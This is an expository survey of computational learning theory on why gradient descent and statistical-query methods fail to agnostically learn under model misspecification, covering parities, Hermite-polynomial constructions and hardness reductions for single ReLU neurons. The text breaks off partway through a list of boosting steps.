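# Computational limits of gradient-based learning under model misspecification

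## What does it mean to fit a model when no model in the class is right?

Computational learning theory studies what an algorithm can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs. Much of the early theory assumes that one of the functions available to the algorithm produced the data. For real data that assumption is usually false, and the most an algorithm can be expected to find is a function nearly as good as the best one available. Gradient descent, the method that trains almost all neural networks, sometimes fails to find such a function on problems where a different efficient method succeeds.

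Suppose an input x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its label y always equals x², and a learner (any algorithm that turns examples into a prediction rule) may use only straight lines. The line with the lowest average squared error is x − 1/6, which is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Its average squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

The straight lines are the *model class*, the set of functions that a learner may use or that its result is compared against. The *squared loss* of a function f is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the data distribution. *OPT* is the loss of the best function in the class on that distribution, so for lines on this parabola OPT is 1/180. The problem is *misspecified* because no function in the class matches the process that produced the data. If the labels came from a line, the problem would be *realizable*.

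A positive OPT does not prove misspecification, because noise in the labels can also make OPT positive. Suppose the labels come from a true line plus random error with mean zero and variance 0.04. Even the true line then has a squared loss of 0.04, but the problem still counts as realizable because such error averages out as examples accumulate. Usage varies, however, and *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) calls every problem with OPT above zero non-realizable.

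*Agnostic learning* makes no assumptions about the labels and judges the learner against the best function in the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) chose the name in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* because the algorithm's designer may know nothing about the source of the labels. They require the algorithm to output, with high probability, a function with loss at most OPT + ε, for whatever small ε the user picks. The target is relative to OPT because an absolute target can be impossible to reach. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give an example in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* where the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the input. No function predicts those labels correctly more than half the time, but a learner can still try to do almost as well as the best function in its class.

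### Additive and constant-factor guarantees

An *additive guarantee* bounds the loss by OPT + ε. A *constant-factor guarantee*, also written O(OPT) + ε, is weaker and bounds the loss by C·OPT + ε for some fixed number C. If OPT = 0.01 and ε is negligible, the additive guarantee limits the loss to about 0.01, while a constant-factor guarantee with C = 5 allows a loss of about 0.05. More data and time shrink ε but do not reduce C.

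When OPT is zero, the two guarantees are the same. A constant-factor guarantee is useful when the class is nearly right, but it can be worthless when OPT is large. Suppose the labels have variance 1, so that always guessing their mean gives a loss of 1. If OPT is 0.3, then C = 5 permits a loss of 1.5, which is worse than guessing the mean. It also matters that C is a constant. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, require that it not depend on the number of input dimensions or on any other parameter of the problem.

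Some results fall between the two. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) use "semi-agnostic" for a loss of at most (1 + c)·OPT + ε, where the user can make c as small as desired. Their results concern yes-or-no classifiers, for which the loss is the error rate. The running time grows as a power of the input dimension, and the exponent depends on c but not on ε. For one of the classes they study, the bound on that exponent grows roughly as 1/c⁴, so halving c multiplies the bound by about 16.

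The same value of OPT can also describe very different data. For a yes-or-no classifier, OPT = 0.01 means that the best function gets one label in a hundred wrong. Under squared loss, it could mean that one label in a hundred is off by 1, or that every label is off by 0.1. *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) notes that under squared loss, unlike in classification, an adversary can corrupt every label.

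### Three reasons for a bad fit

A trained model can do badly because its class is too poor, because the data say too little, or because finding the good model takes too long. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turned this into an equation. Write E(f) for the expected loss of f, and let f* be the best predictor of any kind, g the best function in the class, h the function in the class with the lowest average loss on the training sample, and k the function that training actually returns. Then

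E(k) − E(f*) = [E(g) − E(f*)] + [E(h) − E(g)] + [E(k) − E(h)].

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Suppose that training on the parabola returns a line with loss 0.020, and that the best line for that sample has loss 0.008. The approximation error is then 0.0056, the estimation error 0.0024 and the optimization error 0.012, so more training would help most.

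Theorists still use this split for neural networks. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on all three errors and notes that the classical analyses set the optimization error to zero by assuming that training finds the exact minimum on the sample. That assumption leaves any computational difficulty out of the analysis.

A failure is computational, rather than one of the other two kinds, if the learner would succeed with unlimited computing time. Unlimited time would not help if the class is too poor, since a computer that tried every line would still end at 1/180. It also would not help if the data contain too little information, often because the sample is too small, but data can also be of the wrong kind. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) describes three equally common kinds of input and two linear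 classifiers, each of which gets a different kind wrong. Both have an error rate of one third. If one mistake is far more harmful than the other, such as misreading a stop sign rather than a post-box, no number of correct labels is enough to determine which classifier is better.

Unlimited time would let the learner succeed only in the third case. The standard example is halfspaces, which are classifiers that label points on one side of a flat boundary yes and points on the other side no. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) states that agnostically learning a halfspace in n dimensions takes on the order of n/ε² examples. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is about 10,000, a small dataset. With unlimited time, a learner could check every way a halfspace can divide those points and keep the best, but there can be more than 10²⁰⁰ such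 ways. No known shortcut works for arbitrary inputs, because even doing slightly better than a coin flip is computationally hard in that setting.

A computational limit is a statement that no method in some family reaches the target in reasonable time. The family can be all algorithms or a narrower one, such as gradient methods, in which case a method outside the family may still succeed. A large optimization error in one training run does not establish a limit, because someone may have stopped the run early or chosen a bad step size.

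### Efficient, proper and improper learners

"Reasonable time" conventionally means *polynomial time*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the problem size, which here usually means the input dimension d and 1/ε. At d = 100, d³ is a million and 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰.

The restrictions on a learner's output also matter. A *proper* learner must return a member of the model class, while an *improper* learner may return any function whose loss is at most slightly higher than the best in the class. Kearns and colleagues allow improper learning in their definition, which distinguishes the class of functions the learner may return from the "touchstone" class against which its loss is compared.

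Letting a learner return a hypothesis outside the class can make a hard problem easy. A 3-term DNF formula is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each of the three parts requires certain yes-or-no variables to take particular values. As *Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (2017) recounts, no proper learner, which must return a formula of this form, handles the class in polynomial time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts doubt. A simple improper learner can do it by using the fact that multiplying out the formula gives a list of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. With n variables there are only on the order of n³ possible conditions, so the learner can start with all of them and delete each one that some positive example violates. The result is usually not a 3-term DNF formula, but it predicts well.

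So a hardness result that covers only proper learners is limited evidence that a class is hard to learn. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025) make this point about disjunctions, the rules that are true when any of several variables is true, in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*. Earlier work had shown that agnostically learning disjunctions is NP-hard if the learner must output a halfspace, but a learner with a different kind of output might still be efficient. The distinction also matters for neural networks, since a large network that competes with a much smaller class is an improper learner. The gap between proper and improper learners can be small when the inputs are well behaved. In *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) gave a proper learner for halfspaces whose sample size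 and running time roughly match those of the best improper learner then known.

### Why theorems fix the inputs

The *marginal* is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. If a learner has to work for every marginal, an adversary can choose one that forces it to solve a hard combinatorial problem. Kearns and colleagues proved this using the problem of finding the function in a class that disagrees with the fewest labels on a list of m points with yes-or-no labels, which is hard for many classes. Suppose the marginal puts weight 1/m on each point, and a proper agnostic learner runs with ε below 1/m. One extra disagreement adds 1/m to the error, which is more than ε allows, so the learner has to return a function with the fewest disagreements. A fast learner would therefore solve the combinatorial problem fast.

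Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* that, with arbitrary inputs, no polynomial-time learner for a single neuron, even an improper one, gets within any constant factor of OPT. The result holds for statistical-query algorithms, a restricted but broad class, and for general algorithms if a well-studied assumption about certain logic formulas is true.

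Results like this may reflect contrived inputs more than the difficulty of learning. Theorists therefore usually fix the marginal distribution of the inputs and leave the labels arbitrary. They commonly choose the standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. This distribution is the same in every direction, and many averages under it have exact formulas. Constant-factor guarantees are then possible for a neuron, although Wang and colleagues note that hardness results still rule out C = 1.

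Fixing the marginal affects positive and negative results differently. A method that works on Gaussian inputs may fail on photographs or text. A hardness result for Gaussian inputs is more informative because it means the problem is hard even when the inputs have a simple distribution, though it could still be easier under some other distribution. Recent work by Diakonikolas and colleagues loosens the assumption by allowing any marginal that is smooth relative to a Gaussian, meaning roughly that events rare under the Gaussian must also be rare under the true inputs. A Gaussian with a moderately shifted mean qualifies.

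### One neuron and gradient descent

A *single neuron* is a function σ(⟨w,x⟩ + b). It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, sums the results, adds a bias b, and applies a fixed activation σ. The most common activation is the ReLU, max(z, 0). With weights (1, −2), bias 0.5 and a ReLU activation, the neuron outputs 1.5 on the input (3, 1). On the input (0, 1), the sum is −1.5, so the neuron outputs 0.

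The neuron is the basic unit of a neural network and one of the simplest nonlinear models. *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020) notes that fitting one is easy in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, Guo and Vijayaraghavan find that gradient descent fails on some data where another polynomial-time method succeeds.

*Gradient descent* starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

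w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss. The bias changes in the same way. For a ReLU neuron under squared loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇L(w) = −2·E[(y − σ(⟨w,x⟩ + b))·1{⟨w,x⟩ + b > 0}·x].

The factor 1{…} equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so inputs on which the neuron outputs zero don't affect the step. The squared loss for a straight line is bowl-shaped, so small steps lead to the bottom, but the loss for a neuron isn't always bowl-shaped. If the bias is so negative that the neuron is almost never active, the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move, even if they fit the data poorly.

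In the formula above, L is the *population loss*, the average loss over the whole data distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly in practice, but it is useful in theory because using it amounts to having unlimited data, which rules out a small sample as the cause of a failure. Real training uses a finite set of n examples. Bottou and Bousquet compare full gradient descent, which averages over all n examples at every step, with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which uses one randomly chosen example per step and so needs about 1/n as much computation per step.

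*One-pass SGD* uses each example only once. The current weights therefore depend only on earlier examples, so the gradient on the next example equals, on average, the population gradient at those weights. This makes one-pass SGD a noisy version of gradient descent on the population loss, with one step per example. This no longer holds when the algorithm reuses an example, because the weights already depend on it.

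### Reward models

A *reward model* is trained on human ratings or comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the system further. When people compare two outputs, a and b, and pick the better one, developers usually relate the choices to scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that a person prefers a with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training looks for the function r in the model class that makes the recorded choices most probable. The model can be misspecified because the true reward lies outside the class or because people don't choose as the formula assumes. If they usually prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no scores fit, because r(a) would have to exceed itself. Comparisons can also carry too little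 information. Bhatia and colleagues studied a related problem, in which people compare decisions and the learner must find the best decision rule in a class. When no rule in the class is right, comparisons between two decisions for the same input can leave an error that never shrinks to zero. If each comparison covers k inputs at once, this part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

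## How can one prove that a whole family of training methods must fail?

Learning theorists prove limits that hold for every network, starting point and step size by restricting how a method may use its data. They then show that no method obeying the restriction can succeed, however much it computes between uses of the data. Most of these proofs rely on a restriction that Kearns introduced in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, which lets a learner obtain approximate averages over the whole distribution but never see individual examples.

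A proof that every training method in a family must fail has to cover a set of possible targets, because if only one data distribution were possible, an algorithm could print the right answer without looking at any data (Misiakiewicz, 2025, *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*).

### Statistical queries

A *statistical query* (SQ) consists of a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a number τ > 0, the *tolerance*. The learner submits it to an imaginary device, the *oracle*, which returns some number v with

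|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ.

For example, φ could equal 1 when the label is 1 and the first input coordinate is positive, and 0 otherwise. If φ equals 1 in 30% of cases and τ = 0.05, the oracle may return anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The learner can choose each query based on earlier replies, and it succeeds only if it reaches its target for every sequence of permitted replies. The limit on the size of φ is essential because without it, a learner could multiply its queries by 1,000 and in effect divide the tolerance by 1,000.

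Kearns designed the statistical query model to find algorithms that tolerate noise. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and noise flips each one with probability η, below one half. For every function g, the noise shrinks the average of y·g(x) by the factor 1 − 2η, so a learner that knows η can recover the true average by dividing the noisy one by this factor. Kearns proved that any class that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently with this label noise. Practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable was also learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception, parities, became the standard example of a class that is hard to learn from such queries.

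A learner with real data can imitate the oracle by averaging φ over examples. The average of n independent values between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, or about 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) uses 1/τ² to measure how much estimation an algorithm needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 244,000 fresh examples per query are enough to be 99% sure that 1,000 replies are all accurate to 0.01. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

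Any SQ algorithm can run on samples, but a lower bound for SQ algorithms may not hold for algorithms that average samples. Sampling errors are random, whereas the proof allows the oracle's errors to be chosen to mislead the learner. Misiakiewicz observes that the bounds still often match the resources used by the best known algorithms, and recommends reading them as indications of hardness rather than definitive barriers.

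A fixed tolerance is also too pessimistic about rare events. With 10,000 examples, the frequency of an event of probability 0.001 can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.0003, far smaller than a tolerance of 0.01. A refined oracle called VSTAT, which appears in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), accounts for this. For a query with values between 0 and 1 and mean p, its tolerance is the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t), where t corresponds to the sample size.

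### The gradient as a set of queries

Gradient descent on the squared loss fits into this framework. Let f_θ be any model with parameters θ, such as a neuron or a deep network. Its loss is L(θ) = E[(y − f_θ(x))²], and differentiating gives

∇L(θ) = −2·E[y·∇f_θ(x)] + 2·E[f_θ(x)·∇f_θ(x)].

The label appears only in E[y·∇f_θ(x)]. The other average depends on the inputs and the current parameters, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without labels. Population gradient descent therefore gets information from the labels only through averages of the form E[y·g(x)], where g is one entry of ∇f_θ.

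A *correlational statistical query* (CSQ) is a request for an average of exactly this form, again up to a tolerance. *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002) introduced the restriction. A model with p parameters trained for T steps uses pT correlational queries, so a neuron with 100 weights and a bias uses 101,000 in a thousand steps. For a ReLU neuron, the query for the weight w_j has g(x) = x_j wherever the neuron is active and g(x) = 0 elsewhere. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so proofs cut off or rescale the rare large values.

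This derivation requires no assumption about where the labels come from, so it holds under misspecification. Because g depends only on x, the average E[y·g(x)] depends on the labels only through their mean at each input. Under squared loss, labels that always equal 0.5 therefore produce the same population gradients for every model as labels that are fair coin flips between 0 and 1.

The gradients of most other losses are nonlinear in the label. They are still averages of functions of x and y, so they fit the general SQ model but usually not the correlational one. The logistic loss is an exception because its gradient is linear in the label.

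The lower bounds require a nonzero tolerance, meaning some error in the gradients, because perfectly accurate replies can carry an unlimited amount of information. They therefore don't cover the exact population gradient. Whether the randomness in SGD acts like a tolerance is a separate, disputed question.

### Parities

Let each input be a string of d values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a set S of positions, the *parity* χ_S(x) is the product of the values at those positions. If S consists of positions 1 and 3, the input (1, −1, −1) gets the label 1·(−1) = −1. There are 2ᵈ parities, one for each set of positions.

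Two different parities are uncorrelated because their product is the parity over the positions that belong to only one of the two sets, and that parity averages to zero. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂x₃ gives x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1, and x₁x₃ is positive exactly half the time.

Now fix a correlational query g. Since the parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, Parseval's identity gives

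Σ_S E[χ_S(x)·g(x)]² = E[g(x)²] ≤ 1.

Each parity whose correlation with g exceeds τ in absolute value adds more than τ² to this sum, so there are fewer than 1/τ² such parities. For every other parity, 0 is a permitted reply. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) states the same fact as an average: the mean squared correlation between g and a randomly chosen parity is at most 2⁻ᵈ.

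Suppose d = 100 and τ = 0.001, which corresponds to about a million examples per query. If the oracle always returns 0, each query rules out at most a million parities, so a billion queries rule out at most 10¹⁵ of the roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰ parities. Choosing the queries adaptively does not help, because the replies are all the same. More than 10³⁰ parities still fit every reply, but the learner has to return a single predictor. If k parities remain, the squared loss of any single predictor, averaged over them, is at least 1 − 1/k. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1, so the learner has made essentially no progress.

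Kearns's original proof covers all statistical queries, not just correlational ones. Kearns drew the target parity at random and showed that the true reply to any 0-or-1 query then has a variance of at most 1/2ᵈ⁺². The reply barely depends on the target, so an oracle that always returns the average reply is almost always within the tolerance. Unlike many hardness results, this one needs no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

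For gradient descent, this means that the gradient hardly depends on which parity produced the labels, so training follows nearly the same path for almost every target, and a little noise can hide the difference. Misiakiewicz makes this precise by comparing gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each gradient entry to a run in which oracle replies replace the true gradients. If the entries of ∇f_θ are at most 1 in size and the tolerance is τ, the runs can share their randomness so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − √(pT)·τ/s, where p is the number of parameters and T the number of steps. With a million parameters, a million steps, s = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, they coincide at least 99% of the time. For d = 200, those 10¹² queries rule out at most 10³² of about 10⁶⁰ parities, whatever the architecture.

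Without noise in the labels, the problem is easy to solve by a different method, *Gaussian elimination*, which solves systems of linear equations. If we write +1 as the bit 0 and −1 as the bit 1, the label is the sum of the bits in S modulo 2. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknown bits that record which positions belong to S. With three positions, suppose the input 010 has label 0, 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 1. The first example shows that position 2 is not in S, and the other two then show that positions 1 and 3 are. Gaussian elimination solves such equations in roughly d³ steps. For d = 100, 110 examples are enough. A wrong subset fits all of them with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ wrong subsets, so the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is below one in a thousand.

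Gradient descent therefore does not fail here for lack of data. If the model is a neural network, the class is also rich enough, since Misiakiewicz shows that one layer of k ReLU neurons, plus a constant, can represent any parity of k positions exactly. For instance, if X = x₁ + x₂, then 1 − max(X + 2, 0) + 2·max(X, 0) equals x₁x₂ on all four inputs. A model that only reweights a fixed, moderately sized set of features fails for a different reason, which is that such linear classes cannot even approximate most parities. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove this from the same small average correlation that makes gradient descent fail.

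Gaussian elimination needs every equation to be correct. If noise flips 10% of the labels, 110 examples are all correct only about once in 100,000 attempts. Misspecified data usually give no exact equations either, so SQ bounds are more informative there than in the noise-free setting. SQ bounds still do not cover every method that tolerates noise. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave an algorithm that learns noisy parities in about 2^(d/log d) steps, somewhat fewer than the 2ᵈ or so that SQ bounds suggest. If the parity involves only the first log d · log log d positions or so, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, although no efficient SQ algorithm exists. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) calls that class "admittedly artificial" and reports that noisy parities in general are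 widely believed to have no efficient algorithm.

### The general recipe

The counting argument also works when the functions are only nearly uncorrelated. Take N functions, each with an average square of 1, whose pairwise correlations are at most ε in size. Suppose that m of them have a correlation larger than τ in size with a query g. Flip signs so that these correlations are all positive, and add the m functions together. The correlation of the sum with g is more than mτ. The average square of the sum is at most m + m²ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its correlation with g is at most √(m + m²ε). Comparing the two gives

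m ≤ 1/(τ² − ε), provided that τ² > ε.

Reyzin credits this short proof to Szörényi. For example, if N = 10¹², ε = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,101 functions, so eliminating half the family takes about 50 million queries. If τ falls below √ε = 0.001, the proof gives no bound. The size of the correlations thus determines how accurate the queries must be, and the size of the family determines how many queries a less accurate learner needs. Misiakiewicz interprets the accuracy requirement as a bound on the number of examples.

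The *statistical query dimension* of a class is the largest N for which the class contains N functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/N. A learner needs at least about Nτ² queries of tolerance τ. Estimating each query from samples takes about 1/τ² operations, so the total running time is at least roughly N. For parities of 5 positions out of 100, N is about 75 million, which is also about how many attempts it takes to try every such subset. A similar bound holds even when the oracle is not hostile. As Reyzin recounts, Yang studied an "honest" oracle that returns the plain average over fresh examples, and proved that the total number of examples must still grow at least in proportion to N.

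If time is unlimited, the number of examples a learner needs depends instead on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Parities on d positions have VC dimension d and SQ dimension 2ᵈ. No class has a much wider gap, because the SQ dimension is at most exponential in the VC dimension.

A small SQ dimension guarantees only that a learner can do slightly better than a trivial guess. Reyzin's example is rules of the form "the first variable is true, or a certain parity is true". Always answering yes is correct three quarters of the time, but improving on that requires learning the parity. Other versions of the dimension measure how hard it is to reach a low error, and Feldman extended one of them to agnostic learning. Reyzin notes that, as a consequence, efficient SQ algorithms cannot agnostically learn even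 conjunctions, which are rules that are true when every variable in a chosen set is true.

Conjunctions are easy to learn when a conjunction produces the labels, but they become hard when something outside the class does. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 unknown variables out of 1,000, with +1 standing for true. The conjunction of those 10 variables is right with probability 1/2 + 1/1,024. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.0005 needs about half that advantage over guessing, so its output must have a correlation of about 0.001 with the hidden parity. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, and any one output can have the required correlation with only about a million. The learner therefore needs more than 10¹⁷ queries to come within ε of the conjunction's accuracy.

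For labels with more than two values, theorists compare whole distributions in place of functions. They choose a reference distribution D₀, often one in which the labels are independent of the inputs, and a family of alternatives D₁, …, D_N. Let r_i(x, y) be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an example is under D_i than under D₀. The reply to a query φ differs between the two by

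E_{D_i}[φ] − E_{D₀}[φ] = E_{D₀}[(r_i − 1)·φ],

so r_i − 1 takes the place of the function in the earlier argument. The correlation of D_i and D_j is the size of the average of (r_i − 1)(r_j − 1) under D₀.

The *statistical dimension* at level γ is the largest number s such that every subfamily containing at least a fraction 1/s of the alternatives has an average pairwise correlation of at most γ, counting each alternative's correlation with itself. If one query with tolerance √γ could separate more than a fraction 1/s of the alternatives from D₀, their average correlation would exceed γ, contradicting the definition. Each query therefore separates at most a fraction 1/s of the alternatives, so telling them all from D₀ takes at least s such queries. A learner that can fit every alternative well can normally also tell them from D₀, so the bound also applies to learning. The definition comes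 from *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique*, which applies it to general search problems as well as to learning.

### Hermite polynomials

Parities require inputs with two possible values per coordinate. For Gaussian inputs, *Hermite polynomials* play the same role. The first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. For example, z(z³ − 3z) = z⁴ − 3z² averages to 3 − 3 = 0. Dividing the polynomial of degree k by √(k!) gives a version h_k whose average square is 1. Any function f with a finite average square is a sum of terms c_k·h_k, with coefficients c_k = E[f(z)·h_k(z)].

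To build a large family, a proof applies one function f along many different directions. If u and v are vectors of length 1, then

E[f(⟨u,x⟩)·f(⟨v,x⟩)] = Σ_k c_k²·⟨u,v⟩ᵏ.

Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. If the lowest nonzero term of f has degree k, the correlation, and therefore ε, is roughly d^(−k/2). For d = 10,000, this is about 0.01 when k = 1 and 10⁻⁸ when k = 4. N is enormous because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The recipe then implies that a correlational learner needs either about d^(k/2) examples per query or a huge number of queries.

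This bound does not apply to a realizable ReLU neuron because the neuron's expansion has a term of degree 1. If the labels come from a neuron with zero bias and a weight vector w of length 1, then E[y·x] = w/2, so d correlational queries are enough to recover the weights. The lower bounds for neurons therefore use labels from outside the class.

Sums of several neurons can be hard to learn even when the labels come from such a sum. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) combined 2k ReLUs in a plane, with positive and negative coefficients, so that all the low-degree terms cancel. They then placed this function in exponentially many nearly perpendicular planes. Any correlational learner that achieves a small constant error on networks with k neurons needs either a tolerance that shrinks like d^(−ck),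 for some constant c > 0, or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. If all the coefficients are positive, the degree-2 terms cannot cancel. The paper's algorithm for this case uses those terms to find the relevant directions and runs in polynomial time for k up to about √(log d).

### Binary and real-valued labels

A bound for correlational queries covers gradient descent on the squared loss. When the labels are binary and the learner knows the marginal, it covers every other statistical query too. If y is 0 or 1, any query satisfies

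φ(x, y) = φ(x, 0) + y·(φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0)).

Substituting y = 0 and y = 1 confirms this. Taking averages gives

E[φ(x, y)] = E[φ(x, 0)] + E[y·g(x)], where g(x) = φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0).

The average E[φ(x, 0)] involves no labels, so a learner that knows the marginal can compute it. The remaining term is a correlational query. Because g can range from −2 to 2, the learner queries g/2 with tolerance τ/2 and doubles the reply. Bshouty and Feldman proved this equivalence. A correlational bound for binary labels with a known marginal therefore still applies when the loss changes, as long as the learner relies on approximate averages of functions of one example.

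The decomposition works for two label values because a straight line passes through any two points. With three or more values it can fail. For example, y² is not a linear function of y on the values −1, 0 and 1. Suppose y = z³ − 3z with z = ⟨w,x⟩, where w has length 1 and x is Gaussian. Every correlational query with a polynomial g of degree 2 or less averages to zero, because y is the Hermite polynomial of degree 3. A query may use y² instead, and for i ≠ j the average of y²·x_i·x_j is 36·w_i·w_j, which reveals w up to its sign. In d dimensions a typical product w_i·w_j is of order 1/d, whereas correlational queries depend on products of three weights, which are of order d^(−3/2).

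Noise-free real labels can make general queries unrealistically powerful. Suppose that a single example (x, y) is enough to identify which of 10¹² functions produced it. A query could then return one binary digit of that function's number, and 40 such queries would identify the function even at a tolerance of 0.4. Evaluating each query involves a search through the whole family, but the SQ model counts only the number of queries. According to Misiakiewicz, Vempala and Wilmes proved that a number of queries logarithmic in the size of the family is enough for any finite family of noise-free functions. SQ bounds for real-valued labels therefore need enough label noise to control the likelihood ratios.

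If the marginal is unknown, the statistical-query and correlational-query models can differ even for binary labels, because a correlational learner cannot obtain E[φ(x, 0)]. Feldman showed in 2011 that statistical queries can efficiently learn halfspaces under every marginal, while correlational queries cannot. That separation implies little about gradient descent, which has access to the inputs and can estimate label-free averages from them. Correlational bounds for a known marginal are more relevant, because they hold even for a learner given the exact value of every label-free average.

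## Can any efficient method match the best single neuron exactly?

Probably no efficient method can match the best single neuron exactly, even when the inputs are Gaussian. Every known method that comes within ε of the best neuron's loss takes time that grows as a power of the input dimension d, and the exponent increases as ε shrinks. This increase is provably unavoidable for statistical-query methods, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that it is unavoidable for all other methods once ε is small enough.

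The goal throughout this section is a loss of at most OPT + ε, called the additive guarantee, when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the labels are arbitrary. Much of the work concerns halfspaces, which are single neurons with a sign activation and whose binary labels simplify the proofs.

### A reduction from sparse parities

*Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans, 2019) gave the first evidence that no efficient method can match the best single ReLU exactly. It showed that an efficient agnostic learner for one ReLU could find a hidden parity in noisy data. In that problem, each label is the parity of k unknown positions among d random signs, flipped by noise with a fixed probability. The fastest known algorithm takes about d^(0.8k) steps, and the hardness result assumes that any algorithm's exponent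 must grow in proportion to k.

The reduction makes the inputs Gaussian by multiplying each coordinate, which is a random sign, by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian draw. The product is a standard Gaussian variable, and the label is now the parity of the signs. The reduction also recodes the labels as 0 and 1.

It then deletes coordinate j from every example and runs the ReLU learner on the rest. If position j belongs to the parity, the remaining coordinates are independent of the label, and no ReLU without a bias has a squared loss below 1/2 − 1/(4π), or about 0.420. If it does not, the parity is intact, and a ReLU with equal weights on the k positions does slightly better. For example, when k = 2 and there is no noise, the label is 1 when the two signs agree. The ReLU's output is largest when both coordinates are positive, and with the best scaling its loss is about 0.341. Repeating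 the test for every coordinate identifies all the positions in the parity.

The ReLU's advantage shrinks exponentially as k grows. For k = 6, the proof guarantees a correlation of only about 0.0014 between the parity and a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1. The learner therefore needs an ε of about 2^(−ck) for some constant c, so k is proportional to log(1/ε). Its running time must be at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)), where Ω(·) means "at least a constant multiple of".

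The same reduction works with approximate averages instead of examples. The bound therefore holds without any unproven assumption for correlational queries, and so for gradient descent on the squared loss. But parities cannot give a much stronger bound, because trying every set of k positions takes only about dᵏ steps.

### Boosting a single neuron

Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, obtained a stronger bound from a different hard problem. Earlier work had shown that statistical-query methods cannot efficiently learn certain networks with one hidden layer. This work included a construction by Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues in which the low-degree terms of several neurons cancel. Goel and colleagues proved that an agnostic learner for one neuron could be used to learn those networks through *boosting*, which builds an accurate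 predictor by calling a weaker learner many times, each time on labels adjusted for the remaining errors.

Each hard network averages k neurons, with positive and negative signs, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The output is the mean of a random label that equals +1 or −1, so an output of 0.6 means the label is +1 with probability 0.8. General statistical queries are unrealistically powerful on noise-free real-valued labels. Binary labels avoid this problem, so the final bound covers all statistical queries, not only correlational ones.

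The boosting procedure has four steps:

1. Start with any bounded function f, such as zero, and use tanh(f(x)) as the prediction of the mean label.
2. Replace each label y by the residual y − tanh(f(x)). If the true mean at some input is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.2, the residuals there average 0.4.
3. Run the agnostic learner on the residuals. It returns a function h whose correlation with them is nearly as high as that of the best single neuron.
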